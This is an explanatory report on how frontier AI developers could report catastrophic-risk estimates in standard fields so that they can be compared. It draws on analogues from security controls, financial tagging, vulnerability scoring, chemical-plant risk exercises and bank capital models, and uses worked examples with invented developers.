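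The European Commission has published a form with fixed fields that companies can use to report serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). There seems to be no equivalent for the risk estimates in Model Reports. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the companies that signed the Code have discussed with the Commission whether to combine their forecasts of future capabilities into one industry view. A common form would help, because forecasts that use different units and dates can't be combined.

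The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a 2023 G7 agreement on AI. Organizations answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk evaluation, information security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organizations took part in the first round in 2025. Since everyone answers the same questions, readers can compare the responses. However, most answers are free text about an organization's practices, so a reader can learn how a company classifies risks but not how large it thinks they are.

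*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It has 28 criteria in six groups, 22 or 23 of which apply to a test with one kind of grader. Under the standard, developers should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the score. They should also compare the score with human performance, or explain why that wouldn't make sense. The standard deliberately covers only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or of any conclusions about risk.

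OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows why test names need version numbers. The report included ProtocolQA, a published benchmark about laboratory procedures, but OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was probably an improvement, but a reader who compared o3's score with another company's ProtocolQA score would be comparing two different tests.

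*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three had gaps, and the most common included missing examples of test questions and incomplete details of how testers had prompted the model. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether the standard changes behavior.

| Field | Anthropic Risk Report | EU Model Report | OECD questionnaire | STREAM |
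|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Threat models, no severity threshold | Risk scenarios, no severity threshold | Company's own categories | Threat that the test relates to |
| Scenario identifier | No | No | No | No |
| Unit and central value | No | Any format | No | Test scores only |
| Period | Date of coverage, no forecast period | No | No | No |
| Models | Yes | Yes, with expected use | Company as a whole | Exact version tested |
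| Baseline | Sometimes, for rivals' models | Human scores on tests | No | Human scores, or a reason for omitting them |
| Interval | No | Uncertainties explained | No | Yes, for test scores |
| Evidence | Yes | Yes, with samples | General description | Yes, in detail |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes, with a comparison | General description | Those active in the test |
| Version and expiry | New report every 3–6 months | Version, change log, conditions for updating | No expiry | No expiry |

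A developer could build a good record from STREAM's evidence fields and the EU Code's version fields, but no existing format has fields for scenario identifiers or for the estimate with its period and type.

### OSCAL and shared identifiers

NIST, the US standards agency, released the first full version of the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) in 2021. A security control is a protective measure, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Government systems need hundreds of them, and organizations used to document them in word-processor files and spreadsheets. OSCAL replaces those documents with linked files.

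1. A catalog gives every control an identifier. For example, a second proof of identity for administrators is IA-2(1).
2. A profile selects the controls that a certain class of system must have.
3. The owner of a system writes a security plan, which explains how that system meets each control.
4. An independent assessor tests the controls and records the findings under the same identifiers.
5. The owner lists the remaining faults and the dates for fixing them.

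The shared list of AI scenarios could be the catalog, and the scenarios a regulator selects for a certain class of model could be the profile. Developers' records and outside reviews would refer to each scenario by its code. A reader could then collect every company's estimate for BIO-2 and the reviewer's opinion of each, without spending days searching PDFs.

OSCAL also handles competing risk scales by having assessors name the system each rating belongs to, so software can distinguish "high" on one agency's scale from "high" on another's. AI developers could keep their own risk labels in the same way, provided the named scale gives a range of probabilities for each label.

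The format doesn't guarantee good contents. A file will pass the software's checks whether its owner describes a control in a careful page or in a sentence copied from the catalog.

### XBRL and company accounts

Extensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL) is a large-scale example of tagging figures so that they can be compared. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring it for company accounts in 2009, starting with the biggest firms.

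Suppose a company reports revenue of $5 billion for 2025. It tags the figure as revenue, using a standard dictionary, and attaches the company's identity, the start and end dates, the currency, and the accuracy, such as "to the nearest million." Software can then gather the revenue of thousands of companies without anyone opening their reports. The dictionary also specifies which figures should add up to which totals, so the software can check the arithmetic.

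Roger Debreceny and colleagues examined about 400 early filings and found that roughly a quarter contained figures that didn't add up, often because someone had entered a number with the wrong sign. Later research found that companies made fewer errors as they gained experience.

Custom tags, which companies may create when nothing in the dictionary fits, were a more lasting problem. In another study of early filings, Debreceny's group found that 40% of these tags were unnecessary because the dictionary already had an element with the same meaning. Automatic comparisons miss any figure under a custom tag, even when the figure is correct and public.

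It is unclear how much tagging helped investors. In a 2012 survey by Columbia Business School, fewer than a tenth of the investors who responded used the data, and the researchers partly blamed errors and custom tags. Elizabeth Blankespoor and colleagues found that trading costs rose around companies' first tagged annual reports, which suggests that well-equipped investors benefited at the expense of others. But Nilabhra Bhattacharya and colleagues later found, over a longer period, that small investment firms were catching up with large ones in how strongly they responded to annual reports. The benefits seem real but slow to arrive, even though accountants had agreed for decades on what "revenue" means.

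AI developers have no such agreement, so they would want many custom fields. European regulators help keep company accounts comparable by making firms link each custom tag to the closest standard one. If A invented a scenario for attacks by a single disgruntled scientist, a similar rule could require A to link it to a listed scenario, such as BIO-2. Readers could then still include A's figure in a rough comparison.

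### CVSS and the people who fill in the boxes

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the assessor makes eight choices, each with two to four options, about how an attacker would use the flaw and what damage would follow. A formula turns the choices into a score.

Take a flaw that lets anyone on the internet seize complete control of a computer, without a password or any action by the victim. The formula gives

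impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8, or "critical." If another assessor thinks the victim has to click on something, the last factor falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8, or "high." Assessors also publish their eight choices as a short text code, so a reader can see exactly where the two disagree.

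Assessors often disagree. In a study published in 2024, Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of flaw and found that they answered several of the eight questions inconsistently. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again later, 68% changed their severity ratings. Choosing a likelihood band for a biological attack in an AI risk report is much harder than using CVSS, in which experienced people answer short questions about software they can inspect.

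Security teams at many organizations also often treat CVSS scores as a ranking of risk, although the scores describe how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, not how likely that is. The association that maintains CVSS also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS is a better model for AI developers because it has a defined event, a unit and a period. But it works partly because attackers exploit enough flaws each month to test the predictions, and nobody will have a comparable record for catastrophes.

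### Formats for AI and the 2026 drafts

Existing formats for AI cover tests better than risk. Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, saves a log of each test with the model, the settings, every answer and the scores. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for listing the components of software, now have sections for AI models. A developer can attach a confidence interval to a performance figure in CycloneDX, but the safety risk field in SPDX accepts only "serious," "high," "medium" or "low."

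Standards bodies have concentrated on process. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is a guide to assessing how an AI system affects people and society. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organizations, are drafting a risk management standard for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools, and not for frontier models as such. A NIST draft from January 2026 covers how to run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. The Frontier Model Forum has published reports on thresholds and types of risk. As of October 2026, none of the four appears to have published a draft that requires developers to report a number for catastrophic risk.

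### A public record and a fuller one

Some of the information behind an estimate would help an attacker. If A published the success rate for each step of an attack, attackers could see where amateurs usually fail and where a model helps most. A also has commercial secrets and contracts with test subjects and customers.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a national AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office receives the whole Model Report unless national security law forbids it. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore give the regulator a full probability distribution and the public only a qualitative description.

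Anthropic's policy has more detail about who can see redacted material. Since July 2026, Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to justify it briefly, which the April version did not require. The July version also narrowed access inside the company. The April version promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but now at least 200 employees will receive it and the rest will get a minimally redacted version. Outside reviewers see nearly everything and must state publicly whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the company. But a full outside review is required only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model capable of automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

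For Developer A, the division might look like this.

| Field | Public record | Regulator's record |
|---|---|---|
| Event, unit, period, baseline, version and expiry | In full | In full |
| Central value and interval | In full | In full, with each expert's answers |
| Scenarios | Actor, target and size of the harm | Means of attack |
| Method | Formula and combined inputs | Success rate for each step |
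| Evidence | Type of test, number of participants, overall result | Test questions and transcripts |
| Safeguards | Types of protection | How often attackers get past each one |

The fields in the first two rows are unlikely to help an attacker plan anything, so a developer should need an unusually good reason to redact them. However, comparable reports let attackers see which company's model adds the most risk and choose it. The benefit to regulators and customers probably outweighs this problem, since attackers can already learn a good deal by trying each model, but it is a reason to keep the failure rates of individual filters private.

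The two records can also differ where they should match. A developer might correct the regulator's version and forget the public one, or give each audience a different number. To help catch this, the developer could publish a hash of the full record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator could then confirm that the code matches its copy and that the public fields are identical in both records.

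### Filling in the form without doing the analysis

The main advantage of a form is that it makes omissions visible. Medicine has the longest experience with this, and has had the CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials since 1996. McCaslin and colleagues cite it as a precedent. In 2012, Lucy Turner and colleagues reviewed studies of more than 16,000 trials and found more complete reporting in journals that endorsed the checklist on 25 of 27 measures, although the difference was statistically clear on only five.

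A complete form can still hold an unsound estimate. A's staff could fill every field in an afternoon by copying last year's values and changing the dates, and the record would pass all the automatic checks. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually produce model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with several teams contributing. People working this way will tend to finish the fields that software checks and neglect the free text, where the reasoning is. Fixed fields also favor dangers that are easy to express in them. A hurried assessor might choose a low band for loss of control to get past the screen, when the honest entry would be "not estimated".

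The problem would shrink if some fields were harder to fill in without thinking. Under STREAM, developers should state what result would have changed their conclusion, whether they decided this before the test, and whether anyone notable disagreed about the interpretation. An outside reviewer could also pick a few records at random each year and ask the company to rebuild the numbers from its evidence.

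Another useful entry would be the input that changes the result most, because a developer can't fill it in without running the calculation several times. For A's median absolute risk, that input is the baseline rate. Doubling it from 0.08% to 0.16% a year doubles the absolute risk to 0.20%, while doubling the uplift from 1.5 to 3 raises the risk only to 0.16%. For the marginal risk, the uplift matters more. Doubling it raises the marginal risk from 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points, while doubling the baseline raises it only to 0.04. A should therefore spend its next research budget on expert estimates of attack rates if it wants a better absolute figure, and on another laboratory trial if it wants a better marginal one.

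## Testing whether two reports can be compared

Even if every developer adopted the twelve fields and filled them in honestly, readers comparing two figures wouldn't know how much of the gap came from the models and how much from the people making the estimates. To find out, several teams need to estimate the same thing. Chemical engineers, bank supervisors and researchers who study company ratings have all made such comparisons, and all found large disagreements.

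### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 11 teams analyze the risk from one chemical site. The site's main parts were a sea terminal for refrigerated ammonia, a pipeline and pressurized storage, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. One participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to analyze the site twice with the same software, once on default settings and once with carefully prepared data, to see how much the answer depended on effort. The teams' results differed greatly, but according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the organizers couldn't trace the reasons in enough detail.

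A second exercise, called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those reasons. Seven teams, from organizations such as HSE and the Dutch research institute TNO, analyzed a real plant that could hold 15,000 tonnes of ammonia in a refrigerated tank. They all read the same documents, visited the site once and saw the answers to each other's questions. The main results are in Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

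The disagreement began with the teams' methods and definitions. They identified hazards in many ways, such as working back from an accident to its causes, working forward from the failure of a single device, or going through the plant with a checklist. They also used "catastrophic event" and "likely event" to mean different things, and several teams changed their definitions from one project to the next.

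Six of the seven teams then estimated how often each of 11 specified accidents would happen, while the seventh counted the safety barriers that would have to fail. For some accidents, the highest estimate was thousands of times the lowest, partly because the teams had made different assumptions about the plant. For one pipe, one team analyzed a 5-meter stretch and two others analyzed 1,500 meters. Some teams ignored the hours when equipment stood idle, and some took different failure rates from the same data source.

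The organizers fixed the length of pipe, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and asked for new estimates.

| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest estimate, first round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurized tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
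| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Common assumptions removed most of the disagreement about pipes but little of the disagreement about unloading arms. One team had split the truck accident into four causes, found data for only one, and guessed the other three. Its guesses dominated the result. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. The disagreement about the truck's tank grew, because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its first estimate.

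Even when teams used the same name for a scenario, they sometimes modeled different events. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished instantly. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke and the outer concrete wall held the ammonia, and one assumed the loss of 40% of the roof. Their estimates of how far a lethal concentration would reach ran from 250 meters to almost 5 kilometers. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise. AI developers have at least as much room to interpret "a successful attack" on a hospital network differently.

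At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, one team's curve implied an accident affecting 20 people and another's implied 2,000. For a burst pressurized tank, a planner would have drawn the lethal zone at 570 meters using one team's figures and 3,800 meters using another's.

The teams did largely agree about which accidents were most and least likely, and every team that calculated the risk to society put the plant above the Dutch limit. The organizers had invented a dense population around the plant to make differences easier to see. One team gave the highest frequency for nine of the 11 accidents in the first round. Pollsters call a consistent lean like this a house effect. It matters little when a reader compares two estimates from the same team, but it can ruin a comparison between teams.

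Readers can't detect a house effect from a developer's own uncertainty range. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' central estimates. The hypothetical Developer A's 90% interval, from 0.01% to 1% a year, reflects only the views of A's staff, and another company's staff could easily give a central estimate outside it.

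### Banks with identical portfolios

Large banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gave 15 banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios to test whether differences in reported risk came from the banks' holdings or their models. It published the results in January 2013 in its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)*. For the most diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Roughly a quarter of the variation arose because supervisors make some banks multiply their results by a larger factor than others.

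The Basel Committee confirmed these findings in a second test later that year, which also showed that the variation typically grows as portfolios become more complex. Investment Executive reported that banks' modeling choices were again a significant cause. If the same holds for AI, developers' risk estimates will differ more for loss of control than for phishing.

The committee also cautioned that hypothetical portfolios show potential variation rather than the variation in banks' real reports. In a separate 2013 study of loans, it concluded that up to three-quarters of the variation between banks reflected real differences in their loans. Banks mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier but gave them different probabilities of default, much as the ammonia teams agreed on rankings but not on frequencies.

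Unlike the ammonia teams, banks have a motive to underestimate risk, because a lower estimate lets them hold less capital. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks' own models predicted fewer defaults than later occurred. AI developers have a similar motive if a low risk estimate spares them expensive safeguards, so a test among neutral experts would probably understate the problem.

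In response, the Basel Committee set a floor in 2017 that stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk figure below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives, and the European Banking Authority regularly repeats the portfolio test. Its report on the 2019 round, EBA (2020), covers which banks are outliers, what drives the variation, and what supervisors did about it. Anterola and colleagues want something similar for companies' AI thresholds, with a common minimum and a shared procedure for measuring it. Any company could still be stricter.

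### Scope, measurement and weight

*Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and was as low as 0.38 for one pair, whereas credit ratings from different agencies typically have a correlation above 0.9.

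Berg and his coauthors sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labor practices. They then estimated the weight each agency gave each category, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Equivalent in an AI risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: agencies score the same category differently | 56% | Two developers estimate different uplifts for the same attack |
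| Scope: agencies include different categories | 38% | One developer counts cyberattacks and the other doesn't |
| Weight: agencies value categories differently | 6% | Developers use different prices per death |

If disagreement between AI risk estimates divided as it does for ESG ratings, a form that settled scope and weight would remove less than half of it. The rest would come from developers giving different numbers for the same attack, as the unloading arms example suggests. The shares for AI could be quite different, because ESG agencies measure a loose concept. A developer's choice of severity distribution can also change expected deaths by a factor of ten, so it matters more than any weight in the ESG study.

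The researchers also found a version of the house effect. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others, perhaps because the same analyst scored several categories.

### A test for AI developers

Developers could run the same kind of exercise before anyone draws strong conclusions from differences between their reports. An organizer, perhaps the EU AI Office or a national AI security institute, would write a file describing a hypothetical model, including its test scores, safeguards, release condition and number of users. Every developer would use this file and the same reference scenario to estimate how many deaths the model would add each year.

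1. Each team writes down what it takes the event, the baseline and terms such as "attempt" to mean.
2. Each team makes an estimate using its own assumptions.
3. The organizer fixes the number of attackers, the baseline and the severity distribution, and the teams estimate again.
4. The teams estimate the risk from a second, more capable hypothetical model without seeing each other's answers.

The fall in the spread of estimates from the second round to the third would show how much disagreement a standard form could remove. The fourth round would show whether the teams rank two models in the same order and whether a team that gave a high estimate the first time does so again.

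Suppose five teams answer 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 added deaths a year in the second round (all invented). Because the answers differ by multiples, the spread is easier to measure on their logarithms, which have a standard deviation of

s = √[ Σ (log₁₀ xᵢ − average)² ÷ (n − 1) ] = 0.54

or a factor of about 3.5. The gap between two teams has a standard deviation √2 times as large, 0.76, which is a factor of 5.8. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, two teams looking at an identical model would differ by more than 5.8 times about a third of the time, and by more than 31 times about once in 20 comparisons. A reader who sees a fourfold gap between two real reports should therefore be reluctant to conclude anything about the models. Five answers give only a rough measure of the spread, so more teams would help, including some from outside the industry.

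SaferAI's experts needed up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, which is a small amount of work for a frontier developer. Dishonest answers are a bigger problem. If regulators used the test to correct for house effects, a company could give a high estimate for the hypothetical model and a low one for its own, and the correction would make its own model's estimate even lower. The organizer could guard against this by disguising one of the company's released models as a second hypothetical one and comparing the company's two estimates for that model.

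Outside reviewers need testing too. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes a third European exercise, in which officials from several countries each reviewed the same risk analysis and presented their results using the same software. An organizer could likewise give one developer's record to METR and several government institutes. If they reached different verdicts, readers would know not to treat a single favorable review as conclusive. The Joint Research Centre has since published shared accident scenarios for common types of dangerous substance, and had eight teams from national and regional authorities use them to assess two fictitious sites, according to PreventionWeb's *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks*.

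Agreement in such a test wouldn't make the estimates accurate. Engineers can check some of their models against experiments. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes an exercise from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 groups predicted how ammonia would spread in field trials that had already taken place. Slides from HSE (2022) show that predictions from one family of models varied by one to two orders of magnitude, and that in one set of trials most of the models predicted lower concentrations far from the release than instruments had measured. Without the measurements, a regulator could have mistaken this shared error for a consensus.

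Developers can't directly test their estimates of the risk of a biological attack, but they could also predict results that researchers will soon measure. Before the next laboratory trial with novices, for example, each company could record the uplift it expects. A company whose predictions are usually too low would deserve less trust when it estimates the risk of an attack.

### Developers A and B, side by side

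The table compares the two invented developers as far as their information allows. It converts A's 0.2% chance over two years into B's unit, added deaths a year, using the two severity distributions from earlier.

| | A, if attacks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare | A, if they are about three times as rare | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of an attack that kills over 100 people | 0.1% | 0.1% | Not stated |
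| Expected deaths per year, with the model available | 0.92 | 10 | Not stated |
| Deaths per year added by the model | 0.18 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| The same, if A's published figure was a median | 0.49 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| More dangerous model | B | A | |

The ranking depends on an assumption about severity that appears in neither company's original report. With the original inputs, the models tie at 0.8 deaths a year if attacks ten times as deadly are about 4.7 times as rare. There have been far too few biological attacks to show whether the true ratio is above or below 4.7.

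Converting A's median to a mean doesn't change which model looks worse. The last row assumes that the uncertainty about the added risk is as wide as the uncertainty about the total. B's figure may also be a median, and converting it to a mean would raise it from 0.8 to about 2.1. If A's figure were already a mean, B's model would then look slightly more dangerous than A's even with the heavier tail, at 2.1 deaths against 2.0.

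Some of B's omissions are harder to correct for. Its 0.8 may include deaths from cyberattacks, which A leaves out. If B's undescribed baseline includes rivals' models, the right figure for A could be anywhere from zero to the values in the table.

Even if every gap were filled, the difference might mean little. B's 0.8 is about four times A's lower figure and 2.5 times its higher one. With the spread from the invented test, two teams assessing an identical model would produce estimates at least four times apart about 40% of the time, and at least 2.5 times apart about 60% of the time. The sensible reading is that the reports don't show which model is more dangerous. B could help most by publishing its events, its baseline and the kind of average it used.

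### Two versions from one developer

Two models from the same company should be easier to compare, since the house effect is probably similar for both. But companies improve their methods and collect more evidence between reports, and a reader can mistake these changes for a change in the model.

Suppose A first reports a median of 0.10% a year for version 1 of its model, then corrects this to a mean of 0.27%. Later it releases version 2 and reports 0.17%. By then A has surveyed more experts, who think there are fewer attackers than A had assumed, and A's interval has narrowed from a factor of ten either way to a factor of five. Version 2 gives attackers an uplift of 2.5, up from 1.5 for version 1.

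| Step | Kind of change | Multiplier | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, as first published | | | 0.10% |
| A reports the mean instead of the median | Method | × 2.7 | 0.27% |
| A lowers its baseline from 0.08% to 0.06% | Evidence | × 0.75 | 0.20% |
| A narrows its interval | Confidence | × 0.61 | 0.12% |
| A replaces version 1 with version 2 | Risk | × 1.4 | 0.17% |

On a consistent basis, the risk rose from 0.12% to 0.17%, and the part added by the model tripled, although the published figures show a fall from 0.27% to 0.17%. Multipliers also work better than percentage points in a table like this. Because A's estimate is a product, the order in which A makes the changes affects how many points are credited to each step but not the step's multiplier.

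Companies deal with this problem in their accounts by restating old figures. Under international accounting rules, a company that changes an accounting policy normally recalculates the previous year as if the new policy had always applied, and discloses the effect. It also restates past figures to correct a material error, but not when it revises an estimate. For example, a company that learns its machines will last eight years instead of ten changes its depreciation only from then on.

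Developers should go further and restate estimates when they get new evidence. Last year's profit records a period that has ended, but an estimate for version 1 is a claim about the model, which better evidence can correct. Developers should not restate an estimate just because the world has changed. If some attackers have given up, A's old baseline was right at the time. If there were never as many attackers as A assumed, A should apply the lower baseline to version 1 too. A should say which it believes.

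Verbal ratings can also be restated. Anthropic could have rated its February 2026 models under the August definition, which would have separated the effect of the new definition from the other reasons its label changed.

A developer shouldn't overwrite its old numbers when it restates them. Refinitiv, an ESG ratings agency, changed its past scores after revising its method. Berg and two other researchers found that companies with higher scores had better stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original. An investor with only the new version might have believed that the scores predicted returns. The developer's record should therefore show the figure as first published, the restated figure and the reason for the difference.

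Sometimes a developer can't restate an old estimate, perhaps because it has retired the model and can't rerun the tests. Statistical agencies mark this kind of gap as a "break in series" to warn readers against treating the figures on either side as one continuous trend. Developers could do the same.

### A checklist for readers

Before comparing two estimates, a reader can check each field for a mismatch. Simple arithmetic fixes some mismatches. Others need an extra assumption, and the reader should try at least two versions of that assumption to see whether the ranking of the estimates changes.

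| Mismatch | Can the reader convert it? | What the conversion needs |
|---|---|---|
| One year against two | Yes | A constant rate |
| Mean against median | Yes | The interval and the shape of the distribution |
| Absolute against marginal risk | Yes | The baseline risk, measured the same way in both reports |
| Deaths against dollars | Yes | The price per death, with other losses listed separately |
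| Over 50 deaths against over 100 | With an assumption | A severity distribution |
| Exceedance probability against expected deaths | With an assumption | A severity distribution and its upper limit |
| One year against ten | With an assumption | A forecast of how the rate will change |
| Public access against vetted customers | With an assumption | A multiplier, which currently has little evidence behind it |
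| Different kinds of event, with no breakdown | No | |
| Marginal risks with different or undescribed baselines | No | |
| A risk label with no numerical range | No | |
| Safeguards active against safeguards removed | No | |
| A test score against a risk estimate | No | |
| An expired estimate | No, until the developer renews it | |

If any answer is "no", the two reports can't be ranked, however well the other fields match. A's and B's reports aren't comparable by this test because B doesn't describe its events or baseline. The table of their figures shows only how they would rank if B's answers turned out to match A's.

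An upper bound can't always be compared with another estimate. If one developer reports "below 1%" and another estimates 0.1%, the reader can't tell which model is riskier. But if the first reports "below 0.01%" and the second gives an interval from 0.1% to 2%, the first model has the lower risk as long as both companies are right.

The last check is whether the gap is larger than the usual disagreement between teams. AI developers haven't measured that disagreement yet, so the ammonia plant is the closest comparison. For the median accident, the highest of about six estimates was 44 times the lowest after the teams shared their main assumptions. That suggests two teams would differ by more than a factor of eight about a third of the time, even though engineers have decades of failure records for pipes and tanks. A tenfold gap between two developers' estimates of an AI catastrophe is therefore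 weak evidence about which model is safer.
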